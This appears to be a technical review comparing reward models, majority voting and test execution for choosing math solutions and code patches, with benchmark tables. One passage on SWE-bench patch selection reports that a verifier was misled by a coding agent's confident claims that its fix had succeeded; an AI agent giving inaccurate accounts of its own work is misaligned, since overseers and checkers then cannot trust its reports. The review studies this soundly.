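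Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B did worse on the same solutions, and it fell further behind as N grew. But unlike AceMath's reward model, it had not trained on output from this family of solvers. The results by dataset also suggest that familiar solutions matter. In the mixed-pool test, AceMath's largest lead over Alibaba's model was on MMLU STEM (87.0% against 84.2%), the dataset for which NVIDIA had added short solutions. Alibaba's own figures also show a weakness on MMLU STEM. When its reward model picked from eight solutions by Alibaba's 72B solver, it got 80.1% right, slightly less than greedy decoding (80.8%).

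### Labels for steps instead of answers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested whether training a reward model on human labels for each step works better than training it on checked final answers. They built two reward models from the base version of GPT-4. The outcome model learned from 100 answer-checked solutions per problem, and the process model learned from PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They scored each solution with the process model by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct.

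A single solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, now known as MATH500. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process model's lead over both grew with the number of samples. Newer solvers score higher (a plain majority vote over eight samples from AceMath's pool gets 83.1%), but few later comparisons use so many samples.

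The two models had different training data, however. OpenAI had shown its labelers mainly convincing wrong solutions, because labels on obvious mistakes teach a reward model less. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained three small reward models on the same solutions, using the large process model in place of human labelers. The first was trained on labels for each step, the second on the large model's label for the whole solution, and the third on whether the final answer was correct. In best-of-500 selection, the first model did best and the third did worst. The second model's lead over the third suggests that training suffers when solutions with wrong reasoning are labeled correct because their final answers are right. The first model's lead over the second shows that labels are more useful when they locate the error.

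They also tested the large models on exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected, choosing from 100 samples for each problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
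| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The outcome model scored lower than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead comes entirely from the AMC. The model was trained on MATH, which consists of competition problems, so the AMC is the exam most like its training data. The solver's most common answer was also usually wrong on the AMC, which leaves a reward model more room to beat a vote. Either could explain the lead, and the results in the table aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

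Human step labels are expensive, so later projects have looked for substitutes. Math-Shepherd (2023), a process reward model, used labels based on how often sampled continuations succeeded. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on automatic step labels filtered for agreement. The most recent approach, *LeanPRM* (2026), uses step labels from the proof-checking language Lean to train a reward model that reads ordinary prose.

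The case for step labels weakens outside math. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained outcome and process models on shared backbones. On GSM8K and MATH, the process model won, as in OpenAI's test, and the outcome model with the smallest backbone (1.5 billion parameters) did worse than a majority vote. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields from law to physics, the two were level. (The best results came from an outcome model that writes out a check of the solution before scoring it.)

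One reason is the quality of the labels. A language model labeled the MMLU-Pro steps, and when Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the process model's accuracy dropped sharply. Another reason is that labelers usually stop at the first error, so a process model learns to treat everything after a mistake as wrong, even though solvers sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. In ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in math solutions, 15.3% of the solutions Lee and colleagues examined contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. Process models did especially badly on these solutions, and larger process models did worse than smaller ones.

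Longer solutions also give a process model more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of good steps, independently of one another, a flawless 10-step solution has an 82% chance of avoiding a false alarm, and a flawless 50-step solution only 36%. Lee and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a process model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's stays bounded. The bound is less impressive than it sounds, because they assume that the random part of the outcome model's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length. The data give mixed support. Across the 14 fields, the correlation between solution length and the gain over a majority vote was 0.32 for the outcome model but practically zero (−0.06) for the ordinary process model.

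Outcome models use a solution's reasoning when they judge whether its answer is right. When Lee and colleagues kept each solution's last step but replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions, the models became much less accurate. The larger models depended more on the reasoning.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, builds a process model that allows for recovery. For each step it estimates a break probability α, the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and a repair probability β, the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

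p · (1 − α) + (1 − p) · β

Suppose p has dropped to 0.2 after an apparent mistake, and the next step has a 0.1 probability of breaking a correct solution and a 0.7 probability of repairing an incorrect one. The new value of p is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. A checked answer can serve as the training target for p after the last step, while step labels serve as the targets after earlier steps.

This allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of label in one model. On MATH500, averaged over six solvers and values of N from 8 to 128, best-of-N accuracy was 72.0% with step labels alone, 74.2% with checked answers alone and 74.4% with both. Adding step labels to checked answers therefore did almost nothing for choosing a finished solution, but it helped much more with finding the first error in a solution, raising the ProcessBench score from 56.2 to 65.8. The MATH500 result is the reverse of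 OpenAI's, though the training solutions also differ. The checked answers came from AceMath's data, which used 14 solvers, while every solution in PRM800K came from one GPT-4 solver from 2023.

### Solutions from reasoning models

Most of these reward models were trained on solutions of a page or less. Newer solvers write long reasoning before they answer, trying approaches, rechecking them and starting over. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested older math-trained reward models on such reasoning. They used Qwen3-8B in thinking mode as the solver, limited it to 10,000 tokens per attempt, and took problems from six competition sets, including two years of AIME. The table gives average accuracy over the six sets, in percent.

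| Chooser | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 48 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.6 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 | 48.5 |
| AceMath 7B | 45.4 | 41.3 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 46.1 | 48.4 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.7 | 46.1 | 57.5 | 61.3 |
| TrajSelector | 52.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Oracle | 55.6 | 62.3 | 71.8 | 74.9 |

Math-Shepherd scored below random choice at N = 48, but that is probably noise. Four of the six sets have only 30 problems, and on one of them, AIME 2024, Math-Shepherd solved 11 problems at N = 48 but 17 at N = 64. It is safer to say that it did about as well as random choice. AceMath's 7B model was hardly better. It gained one point going from 5 samples to 64, while majority voting gained nearly 14.

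The token limit may have made the reward models look worse than they are. An attempt that runs out of tokens has no final answer, so it isn't counted in a majority vote, but a reward model may still give it the highest score. Competition problems are also far from the training data of some of these models. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites ProcessBench's finding that process reward models of the time typically failed to generalize beyond GSM8K and MATH.

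The last chooser in the table before the oracle is Yu and colleagues' own. It has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the others, and every step in its training solutions was labeled by whether the final answer was correct. Unlike the others, it reads the solver's internal states instead of its text, and all 133,000 of its training solutions came from Qwen3-8B, the solver it would judge. It beat the majority vote at every N they tried, by 3.8 points at N = 48. Yu and colleagues also report a lead with Qwen3-14B as the solver, but the printed average of 67.9% is an arithmetic error. The scores on the six sets average 62.3%, two points above the vote.

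Results from 2026 are more favorable to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tested six solvers, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which solved 51.6% of MATH500 in a single attempt. Choosing among its solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised that to 61.0%, and the paper's new model with break and repair probabilities reached 63.3%. So an older process reward model can still pick out better solutions from a reasoning solver, at least on familiar problems. However, this comparison doesn't include majority voting. In Yu and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM also beat random choice but lost to majority voting by seven to nine points at large N.

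Two other models in that test shared the same recent backbone, Qwen3-4B. The one trained on PRM800K's step labels scored 46.0% when choosing among the reasoning solver's solutions, below the 51.6% the solver scored without any choosing. The one trained on AceMath's checked answers scored 62.4%. A modern backbone evidently can't make up for unsuitable training data. Some of the second model's gain may come from recognizing unfinished attempts, since 51.6% is suspiciously low for a reasoning model on MATH500.

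*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) changes what the labels measure by scoring the beginning of a solution on how much it helps other solvers finish. A group of small solvers attempts the problem with and without the partial solution, and the difference in success rate is recorded. If a solver succeeds 30% of the time from scratch and 55% of the time with the partial solution, the gain is 25 points. A reward model trained on comparisons of these gains was best or close to best in best-of-N selection for four solvers, with N up to 128. Its advantage was clearest for large N, where the majority vote often stopped improving.

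The difference was larger in beam search, which uses the scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, as the search budget grew from 4 to 100, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 23.0% with a process model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels but rose from 57.4% to 73.6% with the gain-trained model.

### Labels, backbone and familiar solutions

None of these experiments trained the same backbone once on chat preferences and once on checked answers, so we can estimate the effect of checked answers only roughly. In the closest comparison, on AceMath's pool, AceMath's 7B reward model averaged about five points more than the chat reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Checked answers could have added at most about that much there, because AceMath's backbone was also better at math and its training solutions were more like the test solutions.

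Increasing the backbone from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 2.1 points to AceMath's result. A backbone that is too weak also seems unable to use the labels. When NVIDIA trained reward models from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, all of them improved on GSM8K with more data, but the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter models hardly improved on the harder datasets. So math labels alone don't guarantee a better chooser than chat preferences do. Math-Shepherd, built on the 2023 model Mistral 7B, picked the correct solution out of ten in only 17.2% of RewardMATH's problems, compared with 20.5% for ArmoRM, a chat reward model, and 57.8% for AceMath's 7B model.

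A reward model's familiarity with the kind of solutions it scores appears to matter at least as much as its labels or backbone. AceMath's 7B reward model beat majority voting by 2.5 points at N = 8 on its developers' pool of solutions, but lost to it on Qwen3-8B's long reasoning by 2.3 points at N = 5 and 4.8 at N = 10. That swing of five to seven points, with the same labels and backbone, is as large as the model's whole lead over chat reward models of its size. The competition problems in the Qwen3-8B test were also harder, but hard problems usually favor a reward model over voting, so difficulty probably didn't cause the swing.

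## How do chat reward models compare with running the code?

Unlike written math solutions, programs can be run, so a chooser can execute every candidate and compare what they do without access to the benchmark's own tests. On short Python tasks, this usually works better than picking the program a chat reward model scores highest. The advantage shrinks on harder problems and depends heavily on the quality of the tests used to compare the candidates.

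### Voting on behavior instead of text

Correct programs rarely match as text, so a plain vote would usually give each one a single vote. MBR-Exec, a 2022 method, instead runs every program on the same test inputs, written by a language model, and compares the outputs. In the strict version, two programs agree only if their outputs match on every input, and the method picks a program from the largest group that agrees. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, also clustered its programs by their outputs on generated inputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest clusters.

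Both methods need only inputs. A unit test also states the expected output, so a program can fail it even if every other program fails too. CodeT, another method from 2022, combines tests with agreement. It groups the programs that pass the same generated tests and multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, use a simpler rule, which ignores agreement among programs and keeps the one that passes the most generated tests:

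argmaxᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if program i passes every case in test j, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a solver writes eight programs for one task and a model writes four tests, the last of which has a wrong expected output.

| Group | Programs | Tests passed | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs sharing one bug | 4 | 1 and 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Correct programs | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Program with another bug | 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

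MBR-Exec returns one of the four programs with the shared bug, because they form the largest group. CodeT and choosing the program that passes the most tests both return a correct program. If one more program had the shared bug, CodeT's score for that group would be 10, and CodeT would choose wrongly too. Counting passed tests would still work, since the number of programs that share a bug doesn't affect the count. But it relies entirely on the tests, so if test 3 were also faulty and no program passed it, all three groups would tie at two tests each.

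*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, June 2026) describes a way to measure agreement among programs without running them. An embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, turns each program into a vector. The method then clusters the vectors and returns the program nearest the center of the largest cluster. This beat a random pick by up to 4 points on HumanEval, compared with up to 17 on MATH500, and the HumanEval results were less steady with larger solvers. The gain on HumanEval is probably small because a program with "<" where it needs "<=" has almost the same embedding as the correct one, whereas running both on the right input would show the difference.

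### Generated tests against ArmoRM

Ma and colleagues compared the execution methods with ArmoRM, a chat reward model, in January 2025. Four solvers each wrote 100 programs per problem. Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests for MBR-Exec and CodeT. The tests for the table's last column came from CodeRM-8B, a version of Llama3.1-8B that Ma and colleagues trained to write tests. Despite its name, CodeRM-8B doesn't score programs. Each execution method could call its test writer 100 times per problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

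| Benchmark | Solver | Random program | ArmoRM | MBR-Exec | CodeT | Most CodeRM tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Llama3-70B | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o mini | 83.0 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| MBPP+ | Llama3-8B | 49.2 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
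| MBPP+ | Llama3-70B | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| MBPP+ | GPT-3.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o mini | 71.6 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama3-8B | 12.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama3-70B | 25.3 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 25.9 | 27.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-3.5 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o mini | 34.8 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 35.1 | 39.2 |

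Choosing solutions with CodeRM's generated tests beat choosing them with ArmoRM in all 12 comparisons. The gap was widest for the weakest solver, Llama3-8B. On HumanEval+, ArmoRM improved that model's score by 8.6 points over a random pick, while the generated tests improved it by 18.4.

On MBPP+, choosing programs with ArmoRM lowered accuracy relative to a random pick for three of the four solvers, by 0.8, 3.9 and 2.6 points, while choosing with generated tests raised it for all four. If these losses are real, ArmoRM tends to score wrong programs higher than correct ones. The 0.8-point loss is three tasks out of 378 and could be chance, but the 3.9-point loss for GPT-3.5 is about 15 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

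Execution generally has the advantage, but on LiveCodeBench ArmoRM beat both MBR-Exec and CodeT for every solver. The margins were small, and ArmoRM never led CodeT by more than about two of the 168 problems. More oddly, MBR-Exec stayed within 0.1 points of a random pick for all four solvers. A working vote over outputs should help on some problems and hurt on others, so results this close to random suggest that the generated inputs mostly failed to expose the differences between programs that execution needs to choose among them.

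The tests are quite unreliable. On HumanEval+, a single test by Llama3.1-70B rejected correct programs 35% of the time and accepted wrong ones 11% of the time. The rule still works despite these errors because it only compares programs with one another. A test with a wrong expected output fails every correct program equally, so it hurts selection only when a wrong program passes it.

Using more tests also averages out some of the mistakes. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they increased the number of tests to 100, and rose most on problems the solver rarely got right. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama3.1-70B, but with 100 tests the two were about equal.

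Tests can help even when the model writing them is not a stronger programmer than the model writing the solutions. CodeRM-8B's tests improved GPT-4o mini's results by 3.4 to 4.4 points, although GPT-4o mini is a far better programmer than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A test writer needs to know the right output for only a few inputs, which is often easier than writing a program that handles every input. Part of the gain for Llama3-8B may still come from a stronger model's knowledge of the answers, since CodeRM-8B learned from tests that the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote.

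Ma and colleagues didn't report greedy decoding, so their table can't show whether ArmoRM's gains would survive that harder baseline.

### Running the tests during training instead

*AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) included greedy decoding. It also used tests to train the reward model instead of to choose among programs, so the model chooses by reading the programs without running them.

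To get training labels, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite existing coding questions and write about 20 tests for each. Many of the tests were wrong, so they had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write a program for each question and deleted every test that its program failed. That left 87,000 questions with an average of 16 tests. They then sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and paired better programs with worse ones. The better program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and have a pass rate more than 40 percentage points above the other's. The worse program had to pass at least one test, because programs that fail everything often have only a trivial fault such as a missing import. They trained the reward model on about 300,000 such pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

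The next table compares how well different reward models chose from 16 programs by Llama-3.1-8B. The average covers nine scores: HumanEval and MBPP with and without their extra tests, four versions of BigCodeBench (tasks that call Python libraries), and LiveCodeBench.

| Chooser | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 42.2 | 47.2 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
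| Greedy decoding | 62.2 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 40.9 |
| InternLM2 (chat) | 55.5 | 54.0 | 15.1 | 37.3 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (chat) | 67.1 | 53.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B (chat) | 61.6 | 56.9 | 18.8 | 41.1 |
| Code-trained, Llama 8B backbone | 59.1 | 57.9 | 19.9 | 41.6 |
| Code-trained, Qwen 7B backbone | 70.7 | 64.3 | 26.1 | 47.7 |

All three chat reward models beat the average sample, by 6.7 to 11.9 points. Compared with greedy decoding, one loses 3.6 points, another gains 1.6, and the Llama-based Skywork model gains only 0.2, even though using it requires generating and scoring 16 programs instead of generating one.

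The gains over the average sample are also uncertain. Zeng and colleagues give the solver's average as 30.6 in this table but 36.4 in another, where they average 64 samples. Drawing more samples makes an average less noisy but shouldn't move it by six points, and they don't explain the difference. If 36.4 is right, InternLM2 beat a random pick by only 0.9 points, while the two Skywork models still beat a random pick by about 5 and 6.

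The code-trained model with the Qwen backbone gained 6.8 points over greedy decoding. Zeng and colleagues conclude that earlier reward models lacked reliable training signals for code, but their own ablation makes that doubtful. When they trained a reward model on a Llama-3.1-8B backbone instead, the average fell from 47.7 to 41.6, only half a point above the Skywork chat model built on the same Llama. The chat model was ahead on HumanEval+. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between chat labels and checked labels, and the labels made almost no difference. Changing the backbone shifted the average by six points, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the much larger amount of code in Qwen2.5-Coder's pretraining.

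The result suggests that a reward model needs to be fairly good at interpreting code before test-based labels can help it. It doesn't show that such labels are useless, because it comes from one solver and one pair of 8-billion-parameter models whose training sets differ in more than their labels.

Training a reward model on solutions from the same solver seems to matter less for code than it did for math. The best reward model was trained on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and still did well on Llama's. It helped less when its own backbone was the solver, where choosing from 16 samples raised the average from 55.2 with greedy decoding to 57.6. On HumanEval+, the same procedure lowered the score from 86.0% to 82.9%.

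No experiment here compares the code-trained model with generated tests on the same programs, so only a rough comparison across two papers is possible. On HumanEval+, choosing from 64 programs by Llama-3.1-8B, the code-trained model raised the score from an average of 54.9% to 74.4%. That 19.5-point gain is about the same as the gain from CodeRM's tests with 100 programs by the older Llama3-8B. On MBPP+, the code-trained model gained 7.4 points, less than half of what the tests added. Scoring code with the reward model may therefore be nearly as good as testing it on some tasks and much worse on others.

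### Pairwise accuracy on programs and on math

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the pairwise accuracy of the same reward models on programs, math and three other kinds of question. They did this in the correctness section of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

Four solvers (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks, 32 times per prompt. Prompts were generally dropped if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since those leave little for a reward model to do. Each remaining prompt supplied five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same solver, so differences in style between solvers can't reveal which answer is correct, as they could in the original RewardBench.

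The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each chooser preferred the correct answer. Guessing would score 50%. IFEval checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions.

| Chooser | MATH | MBPP+ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 79 | 68 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
| InternLM2 7B | 73 | 44 | 67 | 55 | 64 |
| Athene 8B | 71 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 57 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 71 | 54 | 66 | 57 | 58 |
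| InternLM2 20B | 70 | 58 | 68 | 57 | 62 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 70 | 52 | 64 | 57 | 61 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 68 | 74 | 62 | 55 | 62 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 65 | 49 | 70 | 57 | 63 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 63 | 59 | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| Longest answer | 50 | 31 | 48 | 48 | 52 |

On MATH, all nine chat reward models scored between 63% and 79%. On MBPP+, six of the nine scored between 44% and 59%, and two of those did worse than guessing. One of the two was Nemotron-4, which has 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't help.

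Answer length explains some of this, as the bottom row shows. Always preferring the longer answer was right in only 31% of the MBPP+ pairs. Ties aside, preferring the shorter program would have been right about 69% of the time, more often than eight of the nine reward models. On MATH, length did not predict which answer was correct.

The correlation with length may come partly from the way Frick and colleagues collected the programs. Some solvers kept writing nearly identical code, so they were prompted to clearly explain each part in comments, which made the answers longer and more varied. A reward model that scores thorough explanations highly would then favor the programs that were more often wrong. OffsetBias, at 74%, fits this account. It was the only model to do better on programs than on math, and it learned from data designed to remove evaluators' biases. MBPP+ may therefore exaggerate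 how badly chat reward models do on code in general, although ArmoRM's losses on the same tasks in Ma and colleagues' experiment also suggest that they do badly.

Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary language models did no better as judges. On the same pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 86% of the time on MATH and 54% on MBPP+, while GPT-4o mini scored 81% and 54%. Both models can write programs of this kind, but MBPP+ adds tests that many plausible programs fail. Running the tests reveals these failures, whereas a judge that only reads the code has to work out what it does on unusual inputs.

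Weak pairwise accuracy carried over into best-of-N. Frick and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each reward model's choice as the number of answers grew from 1 to 32, and on MBPP+ many of the curves rose a little and then fell. They also give each model a best-of-N score, evidently the highest point on its curve. The longest-answer rule scores 56.8%, presumably the accuracy at N = 1, where there is only one program to choose from. InternLM2 7B (56.2%) and Nemotron-4 (56.7%) never got above that, so extra samples did not help them at any N. Skywork Llama peaked at 58.1% and ArmoRM at 60.2%. OffsetBias reached 81.9%, which shows that large gains were possible.

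### Showing a judge what the program does

Reward models that only read code might judge it better if they were also given the results of running it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,731 votes from people who had compared two programs after seeing them run. Fifteen language models judged the same comparisons, choosing the first program, the second or a tie. Each model judged once from the code alone and once from the code and its execution results, such as text output or a screenshot of the web page.

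Thirteen of the 15 models agreed with people more often when they had the execution results. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached the highest agreement, 66.2%, up from 58.7%. The two exceptions were InternVL3 models, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Their losses came mainly from web pages, games, diagrams and other visual tasks. Both improved by four or five points on algorithmic problems, so they may have been bad at reading screenshots.

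These percentages measure agreement with human preference, which for a web page or a game depends on appearance as well as correctness. On the algorithmic problems, which are the closest to HumanEval and MBPP, execution results helped 14 of the 15 judges and raised GPT-4o's agreement by almost 14 points. All 15 judges were prompted general language models. A typical chat reward model outputs only a score and has not been trained on test logs, so it might not benefit as much.

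### Choosing patches for real repositories

Most recent work on choosing between programs deals with larger tasks. In SWE-bench, a solver is given a software project and a real bug report or feature request from GitHub, and must produce a patch (a set of code changes). Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that people have checked. The solver works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps, so each candidate patch comes with a long record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

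Execution-based choosers run tests on the patch, while execution-free choosers read the patch, usually along with the agent's record, and output a score. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between them. Running tests bases the choice on what the code does, but every project may need its own working installation. Reading the patch takes less work but is less reliable, and the score sometimes depends more on style than on function.

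*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. Its 32-billion-parameter solver resolved 34.4% of issues in one attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, a perfect selector would have resolved 64.4%.

| Chooser, 26 patches per issue | Issues resolved | Share of the gain available to an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 | 0% |
| Execution-free | 42.8 | 28% |
| Execution-based | 43.7 | 31% |
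| Both combined | 51.0 | 55% |

The execution-based chooser first runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then counts how many new tests each remaining patch passes. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write these tests. The execution-free chooser is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on correct and incorrect attempts. It predicts yes or no for whether an attempt is correct, and the probability of yes is the attempt's score. This makes it an outcome reward model trained on code, so its near tie with execution doesn't mean that a chat reward model would do as well.

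The two choosers fail in different ways. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or failed on the correct patch. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes the resulting ties as a general weakness of execution-based choosers, which can't separate two patches that pass the same number of tests.

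The execution-free chooser can always rank candidate patches, but it relies on the wrong evidence. Whether a patch works depends only on the patch, yet accuracy dropped from 42.8% to 37.6% when Jain and colleagues trained the chooser on patches without the agents' records. In one incorrect attempt that the chooser marked as correct, its attention weights were concentrated on passages where the agent said its fix had succeeded. One example proves little, but together with the drop in accuracy it suggests that an agent's confident account of its work can lead the chooser to accept a patch that doesn't work.

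The combined chooser keeps only the patches with the highest execution-free scores, then ranks them by that score plus the number of tests passed. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. A patch that passes seven tests with a score of 0.2 therefore beats one that passes six with a score of 0.9. The existing project tests alone raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and the generated tests added the rest of the gain. Writing more tests was also a better use of computing power than writing more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent, which uses less computing power, raised it to 49.3%.

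Other systems also combine the two. *Satori-SWE* (2025) uses a reward model and unit tests to pick from 50 patches. According to *LatentSift* (2026), CodeMonkeys uses generated tests, and then a language model makes the final selection.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) uses no reward model. It runs the same agent eight times on an issue, and each run produces a patch and its own tests, some to expose the bug and some to check that nothing else broke. It then runs every set of tests on every patch, which gives an eight-by-eight grid of results. This is close to Ma and colleagues' rule, except that the agent writes the tests while it is working on the fix. The eight runs produced an average of 5.6 different patches to choose from.

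The strongest recent execution-free results come from models that simulate a test run. The model in *SWE-World* (2026) reads a patch, writes the test report it expects, and uses that report to predict whether the patch is correct. Choosing from eight patches, it raised the share of resolved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier execution-free models, one of them from R2E-Gym, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same patches. *SWE-Master* (2026) used the same kind of simulation with a stronger solver, averaging three predictions per patch, and raised the share of resolved issues from 61.4% to 70.8%.

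SWE-World's lead may partly come from familiarity with the patches, which its developers' own solver wrote, while the older choosers had learned from other agents' work. Still, its 13-point gain is larger than the gain R2E-Gym's execution-based chooser got from 26 patches, although the solvers and tests differed. A model trained to predict test results seems able to replace some testing, at least on projects like those in SWE-bench.

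## How far can unit tests and answer checks be trusted as the oracle?

The comparisons so far count a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, and a math solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference. Both checks pass some wrong solutions and reject some right ones. Papers also use the word "oracle" for checks that nobody would have when choosing a solution, so comparing a reward model with them is unfair.

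### Three things called an oracle

Hidden benchmark tests run only after a solution has been chosen. In SWE-bench, the solver never sees them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Brown and colleagues used such tests on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, and report that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. A developer who has the 250 patches for each issue but not the tests could solve at most 56% of the issues by choosing among those patches.

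Tests that are available when choosing a solution can be used instead of a reward model. They include the sample inputs and outputs printed with a contest problem, a project's existing test suite, and model-generated tests.

Reference answers in math can only grade a chooser, since they exist only for problems that someone has already solved.

A comparison is therefore fair when the reward model and the tests use only information a user would have, and a separate, stricter set of tests grades their choices. The earlier comparison of ArmoRM and generated tests on HumanEval+ meets this standard. If the same tests choose and grade the programs, every program that passes counts as correct, so the results don't show the tests' mistakes.

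### The ceiling set by false positives

Suppose a solver writes a correct program with probability p. The tests pass every correct program, but they also pass a wrong one with probability f. Someone samples programs until one passes and keeps that one. On each attempt, the chance of a correct program that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong program that passes is (1 − p)f. Failed attempts don't change these odds, so the program that finally passes is correct with probability

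p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If correct programs always pass the tests, the chance that a passing program is correct depends on p, the share of samples that are correct, and f, the share of wrong programs that pass. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, that chance is 0.3 / 0.37, or 81%. With p = 0.1 and the same tests, it is 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one program passes, but not that a passing program is correct.

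For a fixed number of samples N, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) multiplies this ceiling by the chance that at least one sample passes, 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f. The table applies this formula to the two solvers, with f = 0.1. Coverage here counts only correct programs, not wrong ones that pass.

| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Accuracy, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.1 | Accuracy, p = 0.1 |
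|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 81% | 88% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81% | 100% | 53% |

With few samples, selecting solutions by tests is almost as accurate as perfect selection. With more samples, it falls behind because coverage keeps rising while accuracy levels off.

The formula holds for one problem or a set of equally hard ones. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, the average p is still 0.3, but the average ceiling falls from 81% to 72%.

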